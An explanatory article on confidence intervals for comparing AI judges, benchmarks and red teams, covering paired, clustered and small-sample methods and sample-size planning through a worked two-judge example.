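# Confidence intervals for comparing AI evaluators, benchmarks and red teams

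## What is being compared, and what a confidence interval says

A confidence interval is a range of values, computed from a sample, that shows how precisely the sample estimates a quantity such as an average or a percentage. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1934, and many scientific journals now require confidence intervals. People who evaluate AI systems adopted them late. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes an industry that prints the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used any statistical test.

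The omission matters because people act on small gaps between scores. A company deploys the model that answered more questions correctly, or a developer announces that a new version resists attack better than the last one. The gap may be real, or it may be due to which questions happened to be on the test. If the two scores measure different things, even a large gap means little.

### What each comparison counts

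An evaluator is a person, model or organisation that scores the outputs of AI systems. One kind of evaluator, the judge, returns a verdict on each output, such as "harmful" or "harmless", and is now usually a language model. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers collect outputs that already have a reference label, a verdict they treat as correct, and count how often the judge agrees with it. The unit of analysis is one verdict. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a growing body of work on the competence, bias and reliability of the humans and AI systems that decide whether a model has succeeded.

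A benchmark is a fixed set of items, such as questions, tasks or prompts. When researchers compare two models on one benchmark, the unit is the score on a single item, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The unit can change when they compare two benchmarks. If they want to know whether both benchmarks rank the same models in the same order, the unit is the model, so a study of eight models has a sample size of eight, even if each benchmark has ten thousand questions.

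A red team deliberately attacks a system to bring out behaviour that the system's makers want to prevent. The main number it reports is the attack success rate. The name is misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate reflects the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work. For example, a goal might be to get instructions for building a phishing website. A red team that tries fifty phrasings of that request adds only one goal to the denominator.

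### From a score to an interval

Most of these scores are proportions, *p̂* = *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of successes in *n* trials. The hat marks *p̂* as an estimate of a true value that nobody observes. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes this value as a model's average over a "question universe", of which the benchmark's questions are a sample.

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the whole exercise with a fresh sample. For a proportion,

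SE = √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* ).

In a fictional example, Miller gives a model a score of 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions. The standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000) = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points. The same score on 50 questions would have a standard error of 6.7 points, ten times as large, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The standard deviation, by contrast, describes the spread of the individual scores and does not shrink as questions are added.

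The most common 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, meaning that over repeated samples, the method yields an interval containing the true value 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measure coverage by simulation. They pick a true accuracy, generate many artificial sets of right and wrong answers from it, compute an interval from each set, and count how many intervals contain the true accuracy. If a supposed 95% method succeeds only 80% of the time, people who rely on it will be overconfident in their results.

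In a significance test, the analyst assumes that there is no difference (the null hypothesis) and calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would then be. That probability is the P value, and by convention a result with a P value of 0.05 or less is called "statistically significant". As Bowyer and colleagues explain, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the matching 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval is more informative because it also shows which sizes of difference are compatible with the data.

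### What "95%" means

The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, not the probability that a particular interval does. If a laboratory ran a hundred evaluations and every assumption held each time, about ninety-five of its intervals would contain the true value, but nothing in the results would show which ones missed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, that once an interval has been calculated, say 0.72 to 2.88, the true value is either inside it or not, so it is a mistake to say "there is a 95% chance that the truth lies in this range".

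Misreading a confidence interval is very common. Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers a 95% interval running from 0.1 to 0.4, together with six false statements about it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies, reports that only about 2% marked all six as false and that experience made no meaningful difference. That figure is somewhat harsh, because one of the six statements reads "We can be 95% confident" that the true mean lies in the range, and statisticians still argue over whether that wording is wrong. But a Spanish replication found that roughly 50% to 80% of first-year students endorsed each of the false statements, so the errors extend well beyond the disputed one.

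If a researcher reruns an evaluation with the same number of new items, the new score has about an 83% chance of falling inside the old 95% interval, as Greenland and colleagues calculate for the ideal case. The chance is below 95% because the new score has random error of its own. Treating the interval as a 95% forecast of the new score is therefore a second misreading.

Saying that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in a given range requires a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst first chooses a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each possible accuracy was before the data came in. The analyst then updates the prior with the data, and the credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. The probability statement is then legitimate, but it depends on the prior. Arawjo thinks the distinction between credible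 and confidence intervals is largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and he has a point for large datasets, where the two typically converge.

Confidence intervals confuse people, but they seem to mislead readers less than significance tests alone. Lytsy and colleagues report that 39% of Australian students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval.

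### Error bars that do not say what they are

Published charts usually show uncertainty as an error bar, a thin line through each score. The line can represent a confidence interval, a standard error, a standard deviation or something else, so Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007) insist in *Error bars in experimental biology* that the legend must name the quantity. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014) notes that a bar of one standard error on each side is a 68% confidence interval in large samples, but only a 58% interval with three observations. In large samples, a 95% interval is about twice as long as that bar.

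Suppose a leaderboard lists one model at 70% ± 3 and another at 75% ± 3, each measured on its own set of questions, without defining the ± 3. If the 3 is half the width of a 95% interval, each standard error is about 1.5 points and a test of the five-point gap gives P ≈ 0.02. If it is one standard error, the same test gives P ≈ 0.24. A reader would take the first result as fair evidence of a difference and the second as hardly any, but couldn't tell from the leaderboard which one applies.

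Real leaderboards come close to this. According to Arawjo, the data company Scale AI prints its means with a plus-or-minus figure that the full leaderboard explains only as a "range". Anthropic labelled recent results with a note that the bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap resamples the existing data many times to see how much the result varies, but readers can't tell from the note whether the bars are standard errors or intervals, or at what confidence level. The research group Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Arawjo's one good example is METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, whose chart shows 95% intervals and labels them as such. These examples are one critic's selection, not a survey. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints a conference checklist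 with instructions for authors to state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it captures.

Two scores can differ significantly even if their error bars overlap, but many readers assume otherwise, even when the bars are clearly labelled. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap but the test for a difference gives P = 0.03. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, however, the difference is significant at the 5% level under the same assumptions. Calculating the uncertainty of the difference itself avoids the problem. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* (2013) even suggests plotting only the difference, with its own interval, when the separate means are of no interest.

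### What no interval includes

Everything so far concerns chance error, meaning error that would differ on another draw. In AI evaluation, it has several sources besides the choice of items. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists the random sampling language models use to produce text, hardware that does not always compute identically, randomness in the test environment, and the evaluation procedure itself. An interval covers only the sources that the analyst's method allows to vary.

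Systematic error pushes every repetition the same way. Seryakov, in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, uses the example of measuring a cube with a ruler. Repeated measurements reveal the unsteadiness of the hand, but they cannot reveal that the ruler's centimetres are the wrong length. (He once bought two rulers whose centimetres disagreed.)

In his own experiment, Seryakov had a small language model play one poker hand against opponents with different names, 400 times for each name. With one male and one female name, he found a statistical difference and concluded that the model was sexist. With ten names, the model seemed to be reacting to particular names instead. When he changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, the bias shifted to other names. A forum post about one cheap model is weak evidence about language models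 in general. But his first conclusion was wrong even though 400 runs per name had made the chance error small.

More data makes systematic error more misleading. If a judge wrongly flags some harmless responses as harmful, running it on a hundred times as many responses gives an interval a tenth as wide around the same wrong value. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability (sampling variation) from validity (bias and systematic mismeasurement) and say that validity is their main concern. Seryakov believes that handling systematic error is an art without mathematical foundations, and advises varying each arbitrary choice to see what changes. That is too pessimistic for at least one common case, because there are established statistical corrections for a judge whose error rates differ between systems.

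### Two judges and fifty responses

A small invented example will serve for most of the calculations from here on. Two judges, A and B, each grade the same 50 responses, and a researcher checks every verdict against a reference label. Judge A is right on 43 responses, or 86%. Judge B is right on 37, or 74%. Because both judges graded the same responses, the researcher can also cross the results:

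| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 34 | 9 | 43 |
| **A wrong** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | 37 | 13 | 50 |

This is a paired comparison because both judges assess the same items. The 34 responses that both got right and the 4 that both got wrong add nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the 12 discordant items, those that exactly one judge got right. A alone got nine of these right and B alone got three, and (9 − 3)/50 gives the 12 percentage points between 86% and 74%. If the judges can give only two verdicts, the discordant items are the ones on which they disagree, so a researcher who cares only about the gap needs reference labels for only 12 of the 50 responses.

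The two percentages do not determine the table. A and B would also score 86% and 74% if A were right on six responses that B got wrong and B were never right where A was wrong, or if those counts were 13 and 7. A split of 6 to 0 is more one-sided than one of 13 to 7, but the two scores alone do not show which occurred.

We can therefore conclude that A is the better judge only if a nine-to-three split is strong enough evidence and the reference labels are sound. If the person who wrote the labels had looked at A's verdicts first, part of A's lead would be an artefact that we could not detect from any confidence interval.

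The literature contains three views on how to make these comparisons. Miller holds that standard errors from large-sample theory are enough if analysts adjust them for related questions and compare models item by item. Bowyer and colleagues hold that those standard errors work for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually understate the uncertainty below a few hundred, where evaluators should use other intervals. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that attack success rates support a comparison only if researchers have first defined each rate's estimand, the exact quantity it estimates, and can show that the two estimands are comparable and that the rates are valid measurements of them.

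## The view that large-sample standard errors are enough

Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI evaluation needs no new statistics because evaluations are experiments, and other sciences worked out long ago how to analyse experiments. If a score is an average over many items, the central limit theorem gives its standard error. A few lines of algebra extend the result to differences between models, to items that come in groups, and to models that answer the same question differently each time. The analyst doesn't have to choose a prior distribution or run a simulation, and readers can check a claim that one model outperforms another from a few published numbers.

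The fictional model to which he gives 65.5% in mathematics is called Galleon, and he compares it with a rival, Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 mathematics problems) | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (2,500 multilingual mathematics questions) | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

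Dreadnought wins two of the three benchmarks, and by wider margins, but only the interval for Galleon's lead on MATH excludes zero. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably choose Dreadnought, while Miller thinks a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon because of the intervals. That goes a little too far, because the other two intervals are consistent with Dreadnought being six or seven points ahead. He is right, though, that two wins out of three were weak evidence that Dreadnought is better.

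### The central limit theorem

Miller assumes that a benchmark's *n* items are drawn at random from the question universe, which he calls a superpopulation. (Whether real benchmarks resemble such a sample is a separate dispute.) Let μ be the model's average score over the superpopulation, and let σ² be the variance of its scores there (their average squared distance from μ).

When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The total of *n* scores therefore has variance *n*σ². The average *s̄* is that total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

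Var(*s̄*) = *n*σ² / *n*² = σ² / *n*, and so SE = σ / √*n*.

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the average over repeated samples approaches a normal distribution, or bell curve, as *n* grows, as long as σ² is finite. The individual scores need not be normally distributed. A right-or-wrong item yields only 0 or 1, but the average of 5,000 such items follows a bell curve very closely. The usual interval uses 1.96 because a normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time.

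Nobody knows σ², so the analyst estimates it from the observed scores *sᵢ*:

SE = √( Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² / (*n* − 1) / *n* ).

For scores of 0 and 1, this standard error is almost identical to √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), but it also works when graders give partial credit. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report used the 0-or-1 formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Many evaluation programs bootstrap the standard error instead, which Miller considers unnecessary unless the score or the sampling scheme is complicated.

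### One gap, two intervals

If two scores are independent, their variances add, even though the analyst is subtracting one score from the other, because an error in either can widen or narrow the gap:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ).

Judge A was right on 43 of 50 responses, so its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 50), or 4.9 percentage points. Judge B was right on 37 of 50, which gives a standard error of 6.2 points. The standard error of the 12-point gap between them is √(4.9² + 6.2²) = 7.9 points, and the unpaired 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 7.9, or about −3.5 to +27.5 points.

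That would be the right calculation if the judges had graded two separate sets of responses. It is also the only one available to a reader who has two companies' reports, each with a score and a standard error from its own random subset of questions. But A and B graded the same 50 responses, so the researcher can compute a difference for each response. It is +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of the 50 differences is (9 − 3)/50 = 0.12, the same gap as before. The analyst then treats the differences as ordinary scores and puts them into the formula for a single average:

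- The 9 responses that only A got right each contribute (1 − 0.12)² = 0.7744.
- The 3 that only B got right each contribute (−1 − 0.12)² = 1.2544.
- The other 38 each contribute (0 − 0.12)² = 0.0144.

These add up to 11.28. Dividing by 49 and then by 50 gives 0.0046, whose square root is 0.068, or 6.8 points. The paired interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 6.8, or about −1.3 to +25.3 points. It is 14% narrower than the unpaired one, but it still contains zero.

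Pairing helps because some responses are hard for everyone. If the sample happens to include many ambiguous responses, both judges' scores fall and the gap between them barely moves. The unpaired formula treats this shared bad luck as if it could strike one judge and spare the other. In algebraic terms,

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B ),

where *r* is the correlation between the two judges' scores across items. It is 0.29 in the example, but the splits of 6 to 0 and 13 to 7, which would give the same two scores, imply different correlations:

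| Only A right | Only B right | Correlation | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.68 | +3.0 to +21.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.29 | −1.3 to +25.3 |
| 13 | 7 | −0.24 | −5.4 to +29.4 |

In the last row, the judges tend to fail on different responses, and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one. Pairing is still the correct analysis, because the unpaired interval is too narrow.

Negative correlations are unlikely between language models. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of items would. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, which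 is what a correlation of about 0.5 would produce. A reader who has only one model's accuracy and the number of items can therefore roughly estimate the paired standard error.

Pairing results by question may not change which gaps are significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small models on the same 1,497 questions. Pairing reduced the typical standard error of a gap between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 of the 15 possible comparisons were significant either way. However, pairing requires no additional data, only that evaluators keep the item-by-item results. The main obstacle is publication, because readers cannot reconstruct a paired interval from two percentages. Miller asks authors to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

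### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of those questions wrong, so the scores are not independent, and adding up their variances as if they were leaves something out. Such a group is a cluster. Miller's remedy, which he takes from the social sciences, is the clustered standard error:

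SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) ),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same cluster. If two items in a cluster tend to land on the same side of the average, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and nothing much changes.

The adjustment for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with a naive one of 0.44. If two models with these standard errors were two points apart, the naive unpaired interval for the gap would run from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. The clustered unpaired interval would run from −1.7 to 5.7, which includes zero.

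Survey statisticians express the same thing as a design effect, the variance under the actual sampling scheme divided by the variance that the same number of independent items would give. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Miller's published figures for three benchmarks imply the following:

| Benchmark | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Design effect | Items | Effective items |
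|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 9,622 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 3,498 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 2,500 | about 700 |

RACE-H, another reading test, has barely a third as many questions as DROP but gives more independent information.

If every cluster has *m* items and any two items in a cluster have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, because each item contributes its own variance plus its covariance with each of the other *m* − 1 items. MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, so a design effect of 3.5 means that 3.5 = 1 + 9ρ, which gives a correlation of about 0.28. If ρ were 1, the ten versions of a problem would provide no more information than one version.

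Clustering can also affect the standard error of the difference between two judges. Suppose the 50 responses in the running example came from ten conversations, five from each. The nine responses on which only A succeeded came from three conversations, three from each, and the three on which only B succeeded came from a fourth. The analyst adds up the differences within each conversation, which gives 3, 3, 3, −3 and six zeros, and subtracts the expected 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 from each total. The squares of the results sum to 32.4, compared with 11.28 when the responses were independent. The standard error becomes √32.4 / 50, or 11.4 points, and the interval widens to about −10 to +34. The scores and the nine-to-three split are unchanged, but the twelve disagreements now count as closer to four independent observations.

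Miller's figures come from his own employer's models on three benchmarks, but the effect is general. Mandujano Reyes simulated clustered benchmarks under three settings and found that the clustered standard error averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one. The ratio rose with cluster size and the correlation within clusters.

An analyst must also choose the right cluster. Anthropic advises clustering on whatever the benchmark's makers sampled, so if they picked passages and then wrote questions about each, the passage is the cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to a test with several paraphrases of each question, resampling whole questions and keeping each one's paraphrases together.

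### Several answers to the same item

A language model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller splits the score on item *i* into two parts, *sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + ε*ᵢ*. The first, *xᵢ*, is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that item, and ε*ᵢ* is the luck of a single attempt. If evaluators collect *K* answers to each item and average them, the variance of the overall score is

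Var(*s̄*) = ( Var(*x*) + E[σ*ᵢ*²] / *K* ) / *n*,

where σ*ᵢ*² is the variance of ε*ᵢ* and E[ ] denotes the average over items. Var(*x*) is the between-item part, which arises because some items are harder than others. The within-item part, E[σ*ᵢ*²], arises because the model is inconsistent. More answers per item reduce only the within-item part, and more items reduce both.

Suppose the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12. An item with success probability *x* has a within-item variance of *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Collecting two answers per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. An analyst who collects ten answers to each of 50 items and enters 500 as the sample size is repeating the clustering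 mistake, with the item as the cluster, because answers to the same item are not independent observations.

Miller recommends repeated answers but does not measure how much they help in practice. Wang measured this and found that, in comparisons between two models, within-item variance was usually larger than between-item variance, because pairing had already removed much of the variation in difficulty. For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, he calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain was even greater for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Wang estimates that averaging 36 answers per item there would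 reduce the standard error to about a quarter. His data cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and he did not adjust for clusters.

Wang objects to using the spread of total scores across reruns of a benchmark as the error bar, because it leaves out all the variation between items. He imagines two models that each give the same answers every time and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every rerun would reproduce those totals, so the error would appear to be zero. But each total could easily move by five with a different hundred questions, so the lead of two means very little.

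When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the evaluator can remove the within-item part of the variance entirely by scoring each question with the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, even though a model at temperature zero gives its most probable answer and, in principle, always the same one. Suppose the success probabilities of true-or-false items are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every item above one half becomes a certain success and every item below it a certain failure. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per item, the total was already 1/4, so the evaluator has gained nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated answers to each item.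 Wang observed much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Between-item variation dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-item variation at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Changing the temperature can also change the score itself. If the success probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average is two thirds, but at temperature zero the model always succeeds on three quarters of the items. The evaluator is then measuring a different quantity. Temperature zero is appropriate only if people will use the model that way.

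### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. To call a gap significant at the two-sided 5% level, the analyst needs an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap will clear that bar 80% of the time if the true gap lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap δ must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. For a paired comparison, Miller writes this as

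*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B ) / δ²,

where *z*_α/2 = 1.96, *z*_β = 0.84, ω² is the between-item variance of the difference, and the other two terms are each model's within-item variance divided by its number of answers per item.

In Miller's example, the models have no within-item variance, ω² is 1/9 and the gap to detect is 3 points. The formula gives 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake, because he assumes two sets of scores with variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which makes the variance of their difference 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With that value, the formula gives 727 items. His suggestion of 1,000 is best read as an order of magnitude.

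The same formula shows what repeated answers can achieve when nobody can add items. Take 198 questions, ω² = 1/12 and a within-item variance of 1/6 for each model. Moving from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest gap detectable at 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller's own figures, with ω² at 1/9, are 13.2 and 7.5.)

For paired yes-or-no scores, the planner needs only two quantities, the expected gap *p*_diff and the share of discordant items *p*_disc. Medical researchers have long used a formula for this. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study in Nairobi that compared two ways of screening cancer patients for malnutrition, gives it as

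*n* = ( *z*_α/2 √*p*_disc + *z*_β √(*p*_disc − *p*_diff²) )² / *p*_diff².

The two square roots differ because the variance of the item-by-item difference is *p*_disc when there is no true gap and *p*_disc − *p*_diff² when there is one. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a gap of 5 points and expects 20% of items to be discordant:

*n* = ( 1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.1975 )² / 0.05² ≈ 626 items.

About 125 of the 626 items would be discordant, split roughly 78 to 47. Miller's general formula gives 621 items, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. If the items come in clusters, the planner multiplies the number of items by the design effect of the differences. A design effect of 3.5 would raise 626 items to about 2,200.

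The discordant share is usually the hardest number to guess. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it. The share cannot be smaller than the accuracy gap. It should not exceed *p*_A + *p*_B − 2*p*_A*p*_B, the value when two evaluators with accuracies *p*_A and *p*_B err independently, unless they tend to err on different items, as in the 13-to-7 split above. For judges with accuracies of 86% and 74%, the limits are 12% and 33%, and the number of responses needed to detect the 12-point gap ranges from 63 to 176. At the 24% in the running example, it is 129. With 50 responses, the chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points was about 41%, so the inconclusive paired interval is not evidence that the judges are equally good.

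These calculations assume the large-sample version of McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no scores. An evaluator may prefer a version designed for small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that two such versions, the mid-*P* test and the exact unconditional test, need at most three more pairs than the large-sample version for the same power. The exact conditional test has considerably less power. These calculations don't suit a search for rare harms, where the expected number of events may be close to zero.

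### Who uses the approach

Much of the infrastructure for AI evaluation now follows these recommendations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. Inspect's documentation, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, describes a built-in standard error with an option for clustering. By default, Inspect averages repeated answers to an item before computing the standard error. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, on the grounds that the existing statistical methods lacked a convenient implementation.

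Epoch AI uses Inspect to run most models sixteen times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and plots one standard error on each side of the average. It measured 55% ± 3 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Anthropic claimed 65%. Epoch attributes such discrepancies to differences in evaluation settings. To test developers' claims more generally, it used a *z*-test, which divides a gap by its standard error and compares the result with 1.96. For Claude the ratio is about 3.3. However, the test treats Epoch's own average as the true value, so it understates the uncertainty of the gap. A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether the developer exaggerated or used a better prompt.

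Government guidance gives similar advice in less detail. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators to choose the number of items and trials by weighing statistical power against cost. A draft guide to automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

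NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* supports Miller's basic formula, the standard deviation divided by √*n*, for the purpose he had in mind. It finds that the formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, which is a model's expected accuracy over the superpopulation of similar items. The same intervals are too wide for accuracy on the fixed items of one benchmark.

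### What the method assumes

The method requires a score that is an average, such as accuracy or a mean grade with partial credit. For a median or the best of several runs, an analyst needs a bootstrap or a formula made for that statistic.

Large-sample standard errors also require independent draws of items or, if the items are grouped, of clusters. The clustered formula allows any pattern of correlation inside a cluster but none between clusters. If ten of a benchmark's passages came from the same textbook, clustering by passage would still understate the uncertainty.

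Finally, large-sample standard errors require many independent units. Wang considers the normal approximation usable above roughly 100 items. With clustered data the number of clusters matters more, so a benchmark with thousands of questions in a dozen subject areas is a small sample if the analyst clusters by subject. Inspect partly allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's *t* distribution, based on the number of clusters. For the ten conversations above, the multiplier is 2.26, and the interval widens further, to about −14 to +38 points.

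The comparison of the two judges uses 50 responses, only 12 of them discordant, which is well below the sample size the theory assumes. For right-or-wrong scores, UK AISI now recommends the Wilson interval instead, because it remains accurate in small samples and when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

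## The view that small evaluations need different intervals

Bowyer and colleagues object to large-sample standard errors because evaluators increasingly use small benchmarks. Large benchmarks tend to consist of questions that many models already answer correctly, while tests of specialised skills need experts to write and check every item. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath has about 300 very hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME, a school mathematics contest, has 15 problems. Even on a large benchmark, each score may rest on few questions when researchers report topics separately.

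### How the normal interval fails

The usual interval takes both its centre and its width from the observed score. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will get all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and each time the interval will miss the true accuracy. The interval's coverage for such a model is therefore at most about 64%.

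With 19 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. On a 20-question test, one to three errors give an upper limit above 100%. Cutting the error bar off at 100% makes the chart look better but doesn't change the interval's coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they calculated error bars for real models. One of their examples is a 20-question test by the software company LangChain, in which a model must spell out strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. The other is a set of 15 AIME problems from 2025.

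Readers can see that an interval with impossible limits is wrong. More often, the interval looks reasonable but is too short. When a strong model scores too high by chance, its score is closer to 100%, so its estimated standard error shrinks and the interval narrows.

The bootstrap doesn't solve this, because it resamples the observed answers. If all 20 are right, every resample is also perfect and the interval again has no width. Replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's *t* distribution improves coverage but widens the interval. With three questions per model, the multiplier for a single score is 4.3. Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals for the gap between two very small evaluations could be more than 100 percentage points wide.

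### Three intervals for one score

The American statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The normal interval calculates the standard error at the observed score. Wilson instead considers each possible true accuracy θ, calculates the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|*p̂* − θ| ≤ *z* √( θ(1 − θ)/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

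Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation for the two limits:

(*n* + *z*²)θ² − (2*np̂* + *z*²)θ + *np̂*² = 0.

Its solutions are

θ = [ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

Judge A was right on 43 of 50 responses, so *p̂* = 0.86. The equation becomes 53.84θ² − 89.84θ + 36.98 = 0, and its solutions, 73.8% and 93.0%, are the ends of the interval. The observed 86% is 1.96 standard errors from each end, but the standard error is 6.2 points at a true accuracy of 73.8% and only 3.6 points at 93.0%. The interval extends further below 86% than above it because scores vary less near 100%. Its centre is (43 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84), or 83.4%, as if the judge had graded almost four more responses and got half of them right.

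The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses sums of binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a judge would have a 2.5% chance of getting 43 or more responses right. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 43 or fewer right is 2.5%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but because scores change only in whole responses, the actual coverage is usually higher and the interval wider than necessary.

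Bowyer and colleagues base their Bayesian interval on a uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the probability of a particular sequence of 43 right answers and 7 wrong ones is θ⁴³(1 − θ)⁷. Multiplying this by the uniform prior leaves its shape unchanged, so the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 44 and 8, which are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution.

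| Method | Judge A (43 of 50) | Judge B (37 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.4% to 95.6% | 61.8% to 86.2% |
| Wilson | 73.8% to 93.0% | 60.4% to 84.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73.3% to 94.2% | 59.7% to 85.4% |
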